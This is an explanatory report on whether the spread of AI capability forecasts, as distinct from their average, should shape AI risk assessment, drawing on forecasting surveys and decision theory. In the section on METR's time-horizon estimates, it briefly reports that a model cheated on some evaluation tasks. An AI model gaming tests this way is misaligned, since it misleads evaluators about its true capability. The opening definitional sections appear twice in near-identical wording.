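# Should uncertainty about AI capability forecasts count in risk assessment apart from expected capability?

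## What it means to separate the spread of a forecast from its average

Developers, governments and researchers use forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by some future date to assess risk, meaning how much harm AI might do and how much effort to put into preventing it. Since nobody knows what level of capability AI will reach, a careful forecast is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible level. The distribution has an average and a spread around that average. In *Uncertainty*, a policy brief on the economics of AI, Reyes (2026) observes that optimists and pessimists both argue mainly about the expected size of AI's effects and say much less about how widely the possible outcomes vary.

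Two forecasts can have the same average but different spreads. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of software task a system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Suppose two analysts forecast this figure for the same future date. One gives equal odds to 90 and 110 hours, while the other gives equal odds to 20 and 180 hours. Both forecasts average 100 hours, so the spread would matter separately from the average if a government that fears harm from AI should treat them differently.

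Both the centre and the spread of real forecasts change. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed the dates, but the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. That could mean a narrower range of dates, or the same range with firmer grounds for believing in it.

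### The terms

*Expected capability* is the average of the levels that AI might reach by a given date, with each level weighted by its probability. *Spread* is how widely the possible levels are scattered around that average. The most common measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Most published forecasts instead give a range of dates for a fixed milestone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The middle half of that forecast covers 26 years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives one blogger's odds of 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AGI defined differently, as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The central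 date in each forecast is a median, so a forecaster who stretched only the late half of the range would make the average date later without changing the median.

*Disagreement* is how far apart the forecasts of different people or models are, as distinct from how unsure each of them is. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate prediction) answered 2028, and the median member of the public answered 2037.

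People can disagree widely even when each of them is confident. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, in 2027. At about the same time, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google fall further behind such forecasts every month. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

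To measure the effect of a forecast's spread alone, we have to hold its average fixed, but actual forecasts seldom differ only in spread. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) simulated nine cyberattack scenarios at three levels of AI capability, and the estimated distributions of risk widened in almost every scenario as the assumed capability rose. Comparing the lowest level with the highest therefore mixes a change in the average with a change in spread. Economists isolate the change in spread with the *mean-preserving spread*, which shifts probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the average. For example, moving from an even chance of 90 or 110 hours to an even chance of 20 or 180 hours keeps the average at 100 hours. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) proved in *Increasing Risk* that this idea is equivalent to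 two others: adding noise that averages zero at every level of the original quantity, and making a gamble less attractive to every risk-averse person, meaning anyone who never prefers a gamble to a sure sum equal to its average.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that a larger variance is not the same as a mean-preserving spread. For example, one forecast might give even odds of 0 and 200 hours, and another a 99% chance of about 91 hours and a 1% chance of 1,000. Both average 100 hours, and neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. The first has the larger variance, 10,000 against roughly 8,200, but an assessor who worries about extreme capability has good reason to fear the second more, because only it leaves any chance of 1,000 hours.

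*Expected harm* is the average of the losses from each possible capability level, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the use of "risk" to mean expected harm to an influential 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. This is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. Similarly, under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, organisations should rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and allot effort in proportion to expected harm, according to the summary in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

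All these averages require known probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight pointed out that a business that knows the odds of every outcome can spread its losses over many ventures and turn them into a fixed cost, much as an insurer does. He used "risk" for this measurable kind of ignorance and "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure. Few real cases clearly count as risk in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilities are strictly known only in textbook examples with dice and coins, and treating a practical decision as if its odds were known is a simplification, though often a useful one.

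This report uses *ambiguity* for a state of knowledge in which several probability distributions are defensible and none stands out as the right one.

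## What it means to separate the spread of a forecast from its average

Developers, governments and researchers use forecasts of AI capability to assess how much harm AI might do and how much effort to put into preventing it. Since nobody knows what level of capability AI will reach, a careful forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible levels, which has both an average and a spread around that average. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, a policy brief on the economics of AI, observes that optimists and pessimists both argue mainly about the expected size of AI's effects and say much less about how widely the possible outcomes vary.

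Two forecasts can have the same average but different spreads, and the difference might matter. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of software task a system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the number of hours the task would take a human expert. Suppose two analysts forecast this figure for the same future date. One gives equal odds to 90 and 110 hours, and the other gives equal odds to 20 and 180 hours, so both forecasts average 100 hours. Should a government that fears harm from AI treat them differently?

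Real forecasts change in both their centre and their spread. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. (A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) In the group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates hardly moved, but the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. This could mean a narrower range of dates, or the same range with better grounds for believing in it.

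### The terms

*Expected capability* is the average of the capability levels AI might reach by a given date, weighted by their probabilities. *Spread* is how widely those levels vary around that average. Its most common measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Most published forecasts instead fix a milestone and give a range of dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The middle half of that forecast covers 26 years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives one blogger's odds for a different definition of AGI (AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs): 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Both central dates are medians, so they don't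 show every change in the average. If a forecaster stretches only the late half of the range, the average date becomes later but the median stays the same.

*Disagreement* is how far apart the forecasts of different people or models are, as distinct from how unsure each of them is. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), and 2037 among members of the public.

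People can disagree widely even when each is quite sure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, in 2027. At about the same time, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google fall further behind such forecasts every month. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

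Isolating the effect of spread requires holding the average fixed, and in practice the two can move together. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which simulated nine cyber-risk scenarios at three levels of AI capability, the estimated distributions of risk widened almost uniformly as the assumed capability rose. Economists isolate the change in spread with the *mean-preserving spread*, which shifts probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the average. The step from 90 or 110 hours to 20 or 180 hours is an example. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that this idea is equivalent to two others: adding noise that averages zero at every level of the original quantity, and making a gamble less attractive to every risk-averse person, meaning anyone who never prefers a gamble to a sure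 sum equal to its average.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that a larger variance doesn't make one forecast a mean-preserving spread of another, even when their averages are equal. For example, one forecast might give even odds of 0 and 200 hours, while a lopsided forecast gives a 99% chance of about 91 hours and a 1% chance of 1,000. Both average 100 hours, and the even forecast has the larger variance, 10,000 against roughly 8,200, but neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Only the lopsided forecast leaves any chance of 1,000 hours, so an assessor who worries about extreme capability has good reason to fear it more.

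*Expected harm* is the average of the losses from each possible capability level, weighted by probability. It is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to an influential 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, takes a similar approach. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as saying that organisations should rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and allot effort in proportion to expected harm.

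All these averages require known probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) pointed out that a business that knows the odds of every outcome can average its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. Few real cases are clearly measurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strictly known probabilities belong to textbook cases of dice and coins, and that treating a practical decision as one with known odds is a simplification, though often a useful one.

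*Ambiguity* is a state of knowledge in which several probability distributions are defensible and none is clearly the right one. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of a player who has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. One in three is a reasonable guess, but the evidence does not rule out the other possibilities.

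### The case in which spread makes no difference

Suppose each hour of task length causes $1 billion of harm. The government can pay $30 billion for a safeguard that would halve the harm, but it must decide now and can't change its decision later.

| Forecast | Harm without the safeguard | Harm plus cost with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (90 or 110 hours) | $90bn or $110bn; average $100bn | $75bn or $85bn; average $80bn |
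| Wide (20 or 180 hours) | $20bn or $180bn; average $100bn | $40bn or $120bn; average $80bn |

A government that wants the lowest expected loss buys the safeguard under either forecast. It would pay nothing to learn which analyst's forecast is better, since the answer could not change its choice.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If harm equals a + b × capability for fixed a and b, then expected harm equals a + b × expected capability whatever the shape of the distribution, so spread has no separate effect. The baseline therefore assumes that harm rises linearly with capability, that the decision-maker chooses once, and that the decision-maker minimises expected harm, with the cost of safeguards counted as part of that harm.

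The narrow and wide forecasts have the same average only when task length is measured in hours. Forecasters often think of task length in doublings, and on that scale the narrow forecast centres on about 99 hours and the wide one on 60. Widening a forecast while keeping its average in hours fixed therefore lowers its average in doublings. Whether harm is proportional to capability also depends on the scale, so an assessor has to choose the unit of capability before asking how spread affects risk.

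### What breaks the baseline

Harm may not be proportional to capability. If the same $1 billion an hour began only above 150 hours, the narrow forecast would imply no harm and the wide forecast an average of $15 billion. A wider forecast can also imply less harm on average. If harm were proportional to capability up to a ceiling of $100 billion, the narrow forecast would give an average of $95 billion and the wide one only $60 billion.

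The spread of a forecast also matters if the government can wait to learn the capability level before deciding whether to buy the safeguard. If harm is again proportional to capability, then under the narrow forecast the government buys the safeguard in either outcome and still expects to lose $80 billion. Under the wide forecast it does not buy the safeguard if capability stops at 20 hours, and its expected loss falls to $70 billion. This assumes that waiting causes no losses and that a late safeguard works as well as an early one. When a step cannot be undone, such as publishing a dangerous model's internal parameters for anyone to copy, the government loses the chance to respond to what it learns, and that chance is more valuable when the forecast is wide.

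Uncertainty about AI may change people's behaviour before AI reaches any particular level of capability. Reyes estimates that an unexpected rise in this uncertainty, as measured by newspaper coverage, immediately lowers average hourly earnings in the United States by about 0.1%. He favours the explanation that the mere prospect of automation weakens workers in wage bargaining. A table that lists harms by capability level will leave out this kind of loss, because it comes from the uncertainty itself.

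A fourth departure from the baseline is that each developer acts on its own forecast, whereas the baseline has a single decision-maker. Suppose a developer releases a powerful system whenever it expects less than $50 billion of harm. If all developers expect 100 hours, at $1 billion of harm per hour, none of them releases. If their forecasts range from 20 to 180 hours with the same average, the developer at 20 hours releases its system, and everyone else bears the consequences. The disagreement between developers leads to this release, and would do so even if each were certain of its own forecast.

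Finally, there may be no distribution that anyone can defend as the right one, and then there is no single average to compute. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. The midpoint is about 0.13, which neither group gave as its estimate.

This list excludes forecasts that are only wrong about the average. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that unpredictability amplifies every other AI risk, but it mostly cites evidence that forecasters and experts predicted too little progress. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024. Repeated underestimates call for a higher average forecast. They may also justify a wider range, but that requires a separate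 argument.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The statement that spread matters can mean two different things. The weak claim is that spread matters beyond expected capability, because two forecasts with the same average level can differ in expected harm. This can happen whenever harm does not rise in a straight line with capability, as the $0 and $15 billion above show. An assessor who accepts the weak claim needs the whole distribution to calculate expected harm, but does not need to count spread separately.

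A survey by Saeri and colleagues offers a parallel, using severity scores instead of capability levels. Its panel of 272 experts rated AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both averaged 3.49, yet the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may be noise. Still, two risks with equal average scores can differ greatly in expected deaths, because the steps on the scale are very unequal. "Substantial" harm means at most 99 casualties, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths.

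The strong claim is that spread still matters when two prospects have the same expected harm, correctly calculated from the full distribution. In the baseline case, both forecasts imply an expected loss of $100 billion without the safeguard, but a risk-averse government would still prefer the narrow one because it fears a $180 billion loss more than it welcomes the chance of losing only $20 billion.

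A defender of expected harm has a good answer to that example. If a loss of $180 billion is more than nine times as bad as a loss of $20 billion, dollars are the wrong measure of harm. With a better measure, the curve reappears and the weak claim covers the case. The same answer works for delay, changed behaviour and developers with separate forecasts, provided that the assessor models the responses and counts all the losses.

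A better measure of harm helps much less with ambiguity. Lohn points out that a probability of 0.25 may come from an expert with ample evidence on both sides or from one with almost none, and that these are different messages to a policymaker. Expected harm is the same in both cases, so measuring it better cannot settle whether the difference should affect the decision.

Much of the dispute over uncertainty in AI risk seems to come from confusing the weak claim with the strong one. People who warn that unpredictability makes AI more dangerous often mean that harm rises steeply at high capability, which is the weak claim. Critics reply that a proper calculation of expected harm already includes those outcomes, which is an objection to the strong claim. Both can be right, and they disagree only if one side denies that anyone can do the calculation or that its result should settle the decision.

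## Measuring spread and disagreement in AI capability forecasts

The simplest measures of spread require only point forecasts, one best guess from each person. The *interquartile range* is the distance between the value that a quarter of the guesses fall below and the value that a quarter fall above. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the forecast. Suppose five people forecast the length of task AI will be able to complete, and answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours. The interquartile range is 2 hours (from 5 to 7) and the standard deviation is about 1.4 hours. If the last person answers 48 hours instead of 8, the interquartile range stays at 2 hours but the standard deviation rises to about 17. An assessor who relies on the interquartile range could therefore overlook the forecast of extreme capability.

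Both of these measure disagreement between people. To learn how unsure each person is, a survey has to ask for more than a best guess, usually a few percentiles. A forecaster's 10th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. Researchers then fit a distribution to each person's answers and average the variances of these distributions to get the *average individual variance*.

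There are two common ways to combine such answers. One is to take the median of the forecasters' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles, which gives a typical forecaster's range. The other is *pooling*, which gives the distribution of outcomes you would get by choosing a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's distribution. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does both with economists' forecasts of annual US growth up to 2030, assuming very rapid AI progress. The median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.2% and 5.5%, while the pooled range was 1.2% to 6.4%, wider largely because it includes disagreement among forecasters.

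### Splitting the pooled variance

The variance of a pooled forecast is the sum of two parts:

pooled variance = average individual variance + variance of the individual means

In symbols, V[Y] = E[V(Y | I)] + V(E[Y | I]), where Y is the outcome and I is the forecaster chosen at random. The difference between any draw from the pool and the overall average equals the difference between the draw and the chosen forecaster's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the overall average. Squaring this sum and averaging over draws gives the two terms on the right. The product of the two differences averages to zero because each forecaster's draws average to that forecaster's mean.

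Suppose one forecaster expects AI to complete 4-hour tasks and another expects 8-hour tasks, each with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The average individual variance is then 4. Their means are each 2 hours from the overall average of 6, so the variance of the means is also 4. The pooled variance is the sum of the two, 8, and half of it comes from disagreement. Now suppose two other forecasters both expect 6-hour tasks, each with a variance of 8. Their pooled variance is also 8, but none of it comes from disagreement. A survey that collected only best guesses would find a standard deviation of 2 hours for the first pair and zero for the second.

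The two pools have equal variances but different chances of extreme capability, and the chance can be larger when forecasters agree. If each forecaster's distribution is a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the pair who disagree give a 1.1% chance to tasks longer than 12 hours, and the pair who agree give 1.7%. To narrow their forecasts, the pair who disagree might compare evidence, but the pair who agree would need to learn something new about AI. Some economists similarly distinguish "agreed" from "disagreed" uncertainty. An index built from newspaper coverage, like the one Reyes used, measures neither directly.

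### Why forecasters can agree and still be unsure

Researchers often use disagreement among forecasters as a proxy for uncertainty because point forecasts are easy to collect. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, tested this on a survey of American forecasters who gave both point forecasts and probabilities for inflation and national output. Individual forecasters' probability distributions tended to be wider than the spread of point forecasts across the group, so disagreement understated how unsure the forecasters were.

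*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) explains the gap between disagreement and uncertainty by splitting each forecaster's error into a private part, such as a misjudged statistic, and a common part, caused by unforeseen shocks that push every forecast off in the same direction. Only private errors make forecasters differ, so a forecaster's uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of the common shocks.

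For example, suppose private errors have a variance of 1 and common shocks have a variance of 9. Each forecaster's total error then has a variance of 10, but the variance between forecasts is only 1. If the world becomes less predictable and the variance of common shocks rises to 25, the variance of each forecaster's total error rises to 26. The variance between forecasts is still 1, so a survey of best guesses would show no change.

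In AI, a new training method or a war that cuts off the supply of chips would be a common shock. AI forecasts have already moved together. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, two surveys a year apart asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier. The spread of researchers' dates in the first survey did not indicate how far all the dates might shift at once.

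Pooling can err in the opposite direction, by overstating uncertainty. With the original figures, the pooled variance is 11, with 10 from each forecaster's uncertainty and 1 from disagreement. But averaging many forecasts cancels the private errors and leaves only the common shocks, which have a variance of 9. The pooled distribution is therefore too wide to use as a combined forecast. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this general problem, and they pool forecasts to find out where the variation comes from rather than to make the most accurate prediction.

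Disagreement may still be a sign that a question is hard. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of quarterly returns on 232 assets by a panel of seven AI "advisors", all of them Gemini models with different instructions. The panel's average error was 10.3 percentage points on the 25% of assets where the advisors disagreed least and 21.1 on the 25% where they disagreed most. A rule that always predicted no change in price had nearly the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2 points. Disagreement therefore identified assets that were hard for anyone to forecast, but past price swings identified them better. The study covers only four overlapping quarters, and Ramdowar works for the company that runs the platform. Forecasters of AI capability have nothing like a daily price history, so they may find it harder to replace disagreement with a better indicator.

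Panels of language models can agree so closely that their disagreement is almost useless as a measure of uncertainty. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economic experts to impersonate and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For current-year inflation forecasts, the typical standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points among the simulated experts and 0.16 among the human ones. For the following year, it was 0.04 and 0.24. In most rounds, at least half of the simulated experts gave the same current-year inflation figure.

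The simulated panel was about as accurate as the human one, but its agreement is a poor sign of confidence. Iadisernia and Camassa also found that leaving out the expert descriptions did not make the forecasts less accurate, so in effect they had asked one forecaster the same question thousands of times. They tested a single model on economic variables, and forecasts from a mix of models from different developers might vary more, especially on AI capability.

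### What current AI forecasts show

Published AI forecasts show both wide uncertainty and wide disagreement. The middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast spans 26 years, which reflects uncertainty about a single question. The institute's groups of forecasters also disagree with each other, and their median dates for eight-hour software tasks are far apart.

The AI Futures Project's two updates illustrate what each measure would detect. Comparing best guesses would have revealed the change in Kokotajlo's median date in the first update. In the later update, the forecasters' dates hardly moved, so if their ranges narrowed, only the average individual variance would reveal it.

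The starting point of these forecasts is also uncertain. In June 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon (its measure of task length) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if tasks on which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The upper figure is about 25 times the lower one, or between four and five doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. Forecasts extrapolated from METR's figures therefore include this uncertainty about the present as well as uncertainty about the future. If several forecasters use the same scoring rule, they will share any error it causes, and that error won't show up as disagreement between their forecasts.

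### Differences that are not disagreement

Forecasts can differ because they are about different events. The survey of AI researchers that gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires employers to adopt the technology, but that alone seems unlikely to account for the 69-year difference. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, changing a question's framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the first general AI system. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for the former and October 2032 for the latter. This four-year gap comes from the difference in definitions and would remain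 even if every forecaster agreed about AI.

The spread of a forecast also depends on what it assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI dates assume that AGI arrives this century. An expert could accept those dates and still see a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. If we spread the probability evenly between the published dates, including that chance moves the median from 2050 to about 2057, and the date by which AGI has a 75% chance of arriving from 2065 to around 2090. The middle half of the forecast widens from 26 years to about 49, although the expert's beliefs about AI haven't changed. An assessor who compared the conditional forecast with someone else's unconditional one would mistake this difference in assumptions for a difference of opinion.

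Overconfidence distorts the comparison between disagreement and individual uncertainty. If the forecasters who expect 4 and 8 hours each claim a standard deviation of only 1 hour, the average individual variance falls to 1 while the variance of the means stays at 4, so disagreement appears to make up 80% of the total. With normal curves, their 80% intervals run from about 2.7 to 5.3 hours and from 6.7 to 9.3 hours. These do not overlap, so at least one must miss the outcome, and at least one forecaster is probably overconfident. A proper check would test whether 80% intervals contain the truth about 80% of the time, which takes a record of many forecasts with known outcomes, and AI forecasting does not yet have one.

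Some disagreement remains after all these adjustments. The Institute's three groups answered the same question about eight-hour software tasks, and their medians were still nine years apart.

### A survey that measured both

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate beliefs about AI capability from beliefs about its economic effects. They invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy research). They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants took eight hours on average to complete it.

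The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and region. Only two were among the well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers had hoped to include.

Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and unload dishwashers in some homes.
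- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, laboratories that run largely on their own make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents were to ignore whether anyone would adopt the technology.

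Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. A quarter of them gave it 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They were further apart on the slow scenario, where the average was 38.6% and the quartiles were 16.8% and 60%. But the disagreement about rapid progress may matter more for risk. If most of the harm comes from the rapid scenario, an assessor who gives it 20% will expect about three times as much harm as one who gives it 6.7%.

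In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a shorter version of the survey with its own expert panel. The panel's 231 experts gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, with quartiles of 10% and 30%. Experts in the main survey had given it a median of 10%, with quartiles of 5% and 20%. The gap between the quartiles was therefore slightly larger in the panel, at 20 percentage points instead of 15. For the slow scenario it was much smaller, at 19 points instead of 42. Economists make up 57% of the experts in the main survey but only 23% in the panel, so these differences may not reflect only changes in opinion.

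### Wider forecasts under rapid progress

In a survey, economists were less sure about the economy when they assumed rapid AI progress. Their pooled forecast of growth in 2030 had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points overall and 2.0 under the rapid scenario. The range was also wider for later years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that under rapid progress the economists' 80% intervals for 2050 were 1% to 7% for annual growth and 45.5% to 61% for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

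A pooled forecast can widen because people disagree more, even if each person is no less sure. For participation in 2030, the pooled range between the 10th and 90th percentiles widened from 8.3 percentage points overall to 11.3 under the rapid scenario. A typical economist's range, measured by the median percentiles, hardly changed (7.7 points overall and 7.6 under the rapid scenario), so the pooled range widened because the economists disagreed more. They gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, but it accounts for just over half of their total within-scenario disagreement about participation.

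For growth, the typical economist's own range did widen, from 3.0 to 4.3 points. An assessor who saw only the two pooled charts could not tell these cases apart.

### Where the variance comes from

To compare beliefs about AI with beliefs about the economy, Karger and colleagues applied the variance formula twice, first to split the pooled variance into variation within and between scenarios, and then to split each part into individual uncertainty and disagreement. Respondents gave percentiles only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and worked out its distribution from the other two. The results for economists are below, as percentages of total variance. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

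| Outcome | Individual uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Individual uncertainty between scenarios | Disagreement between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Median household income, 2030 | 92.8 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
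| Median household income, 2050 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 81.0 | 15.3 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 73.7 | 25.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 80.1 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about how the economy will perform in a given scenario. For growth in 2030, learning which scenario will occur would remove only about 5% of the total variance on average. Disagreement between forecasters accounts for about 16%, and nearly all of it is about what happens within a scenario. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and much less about how soon it will arrive.

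Disagreement between forecasters sometimes contributes more to the variance than individual uncertainty does. In the AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050, disagreement accounts for 62% of the variance. This could mean that the experts have good reasons for incompatible views or that some of them are overconfident.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reached the opposite conclusion after comparing published forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differ mainly over how fast capabilities will improve, and less over AI's current economic impact, how quickly businesses will adopt it, or how well its services can replace human ones.

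Karger and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they asked the same people about both capability and its effects. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability predicted only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In their written explanations, economists relied mostly on historical growth rates, slow adoption, ageing populations and government policy. The Institute's panel fits this pattern. Its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median forecast of growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both.

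However, disagreement about AI counts for little under this method when forecasters expect AI to have little effect. With two scenarios, the variance from disagreement about which one will occur equals the variance of forecasters' probabilities for rapid progress times the squared gap in average growth between the scenarios. For economists' 2030 forecasts, the published results imply a gap of roughly one percentage point and a variance in the probabilities of about 0.007. The product is only about 0.007 squared percentage points, even though some economists thought rapid progress three times as likely as others did.

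If everyone instead expected rapid progress to add ten percentage points to growth, the square of the gap would be 100, and the same differences in probability would contribute a variance of about 0.7. That is about twice the 0.36 that disagreement about economic effects contributes in the actual survey. Someone who believes that advanced AI would transform the economy therefore has reason to see the pace of AI as the main issue, as Cunningham does.

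The two studies also cover different ranges of opinion. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%. The survey includes few forecasts near the top of that range. Even under rapid progress, the AI experts' median forecast for growth in 2030 was 3.7%. The researchers capped growth at 10% when pooling so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance, and they acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme views in the AI industry. Their result is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but it may not explain their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth.

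The scenarios don't fully separate disagreement about capability from disagreement about its effects. Each one combines office work, research and robotics, so two people could both assume "rapid" progress but imagine AI with different abilities. One might also picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid, and the other AI far beyond that. The method would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about the economy. The researchers think this effect is limited, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

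This problem is more serious for the 2050 forecasts because the scenarios specify AI's capabilities only up to 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045 will appear to disagree only about economic effects. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 12% of the variance in participation in 2030 but 40% in 2050. The claim that economists disagree mainly about effects is therefore better supported for 2030 than for 2050.

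The calculation also excludes respondents whose overall forecast was so narrow, and whose probability of rapid progress was so high, that the combined slow and moderate scenario would have needed a negative variance. This removed 11% to 21% of economists' distributions, depending on the question, according to the main text, but 6% to 16% according to the appendix. For the general public, the share was as high as 42%. Some of these respondents may have held inconsistent beliefs, but for others the fitted curves may have been the wrong shape.

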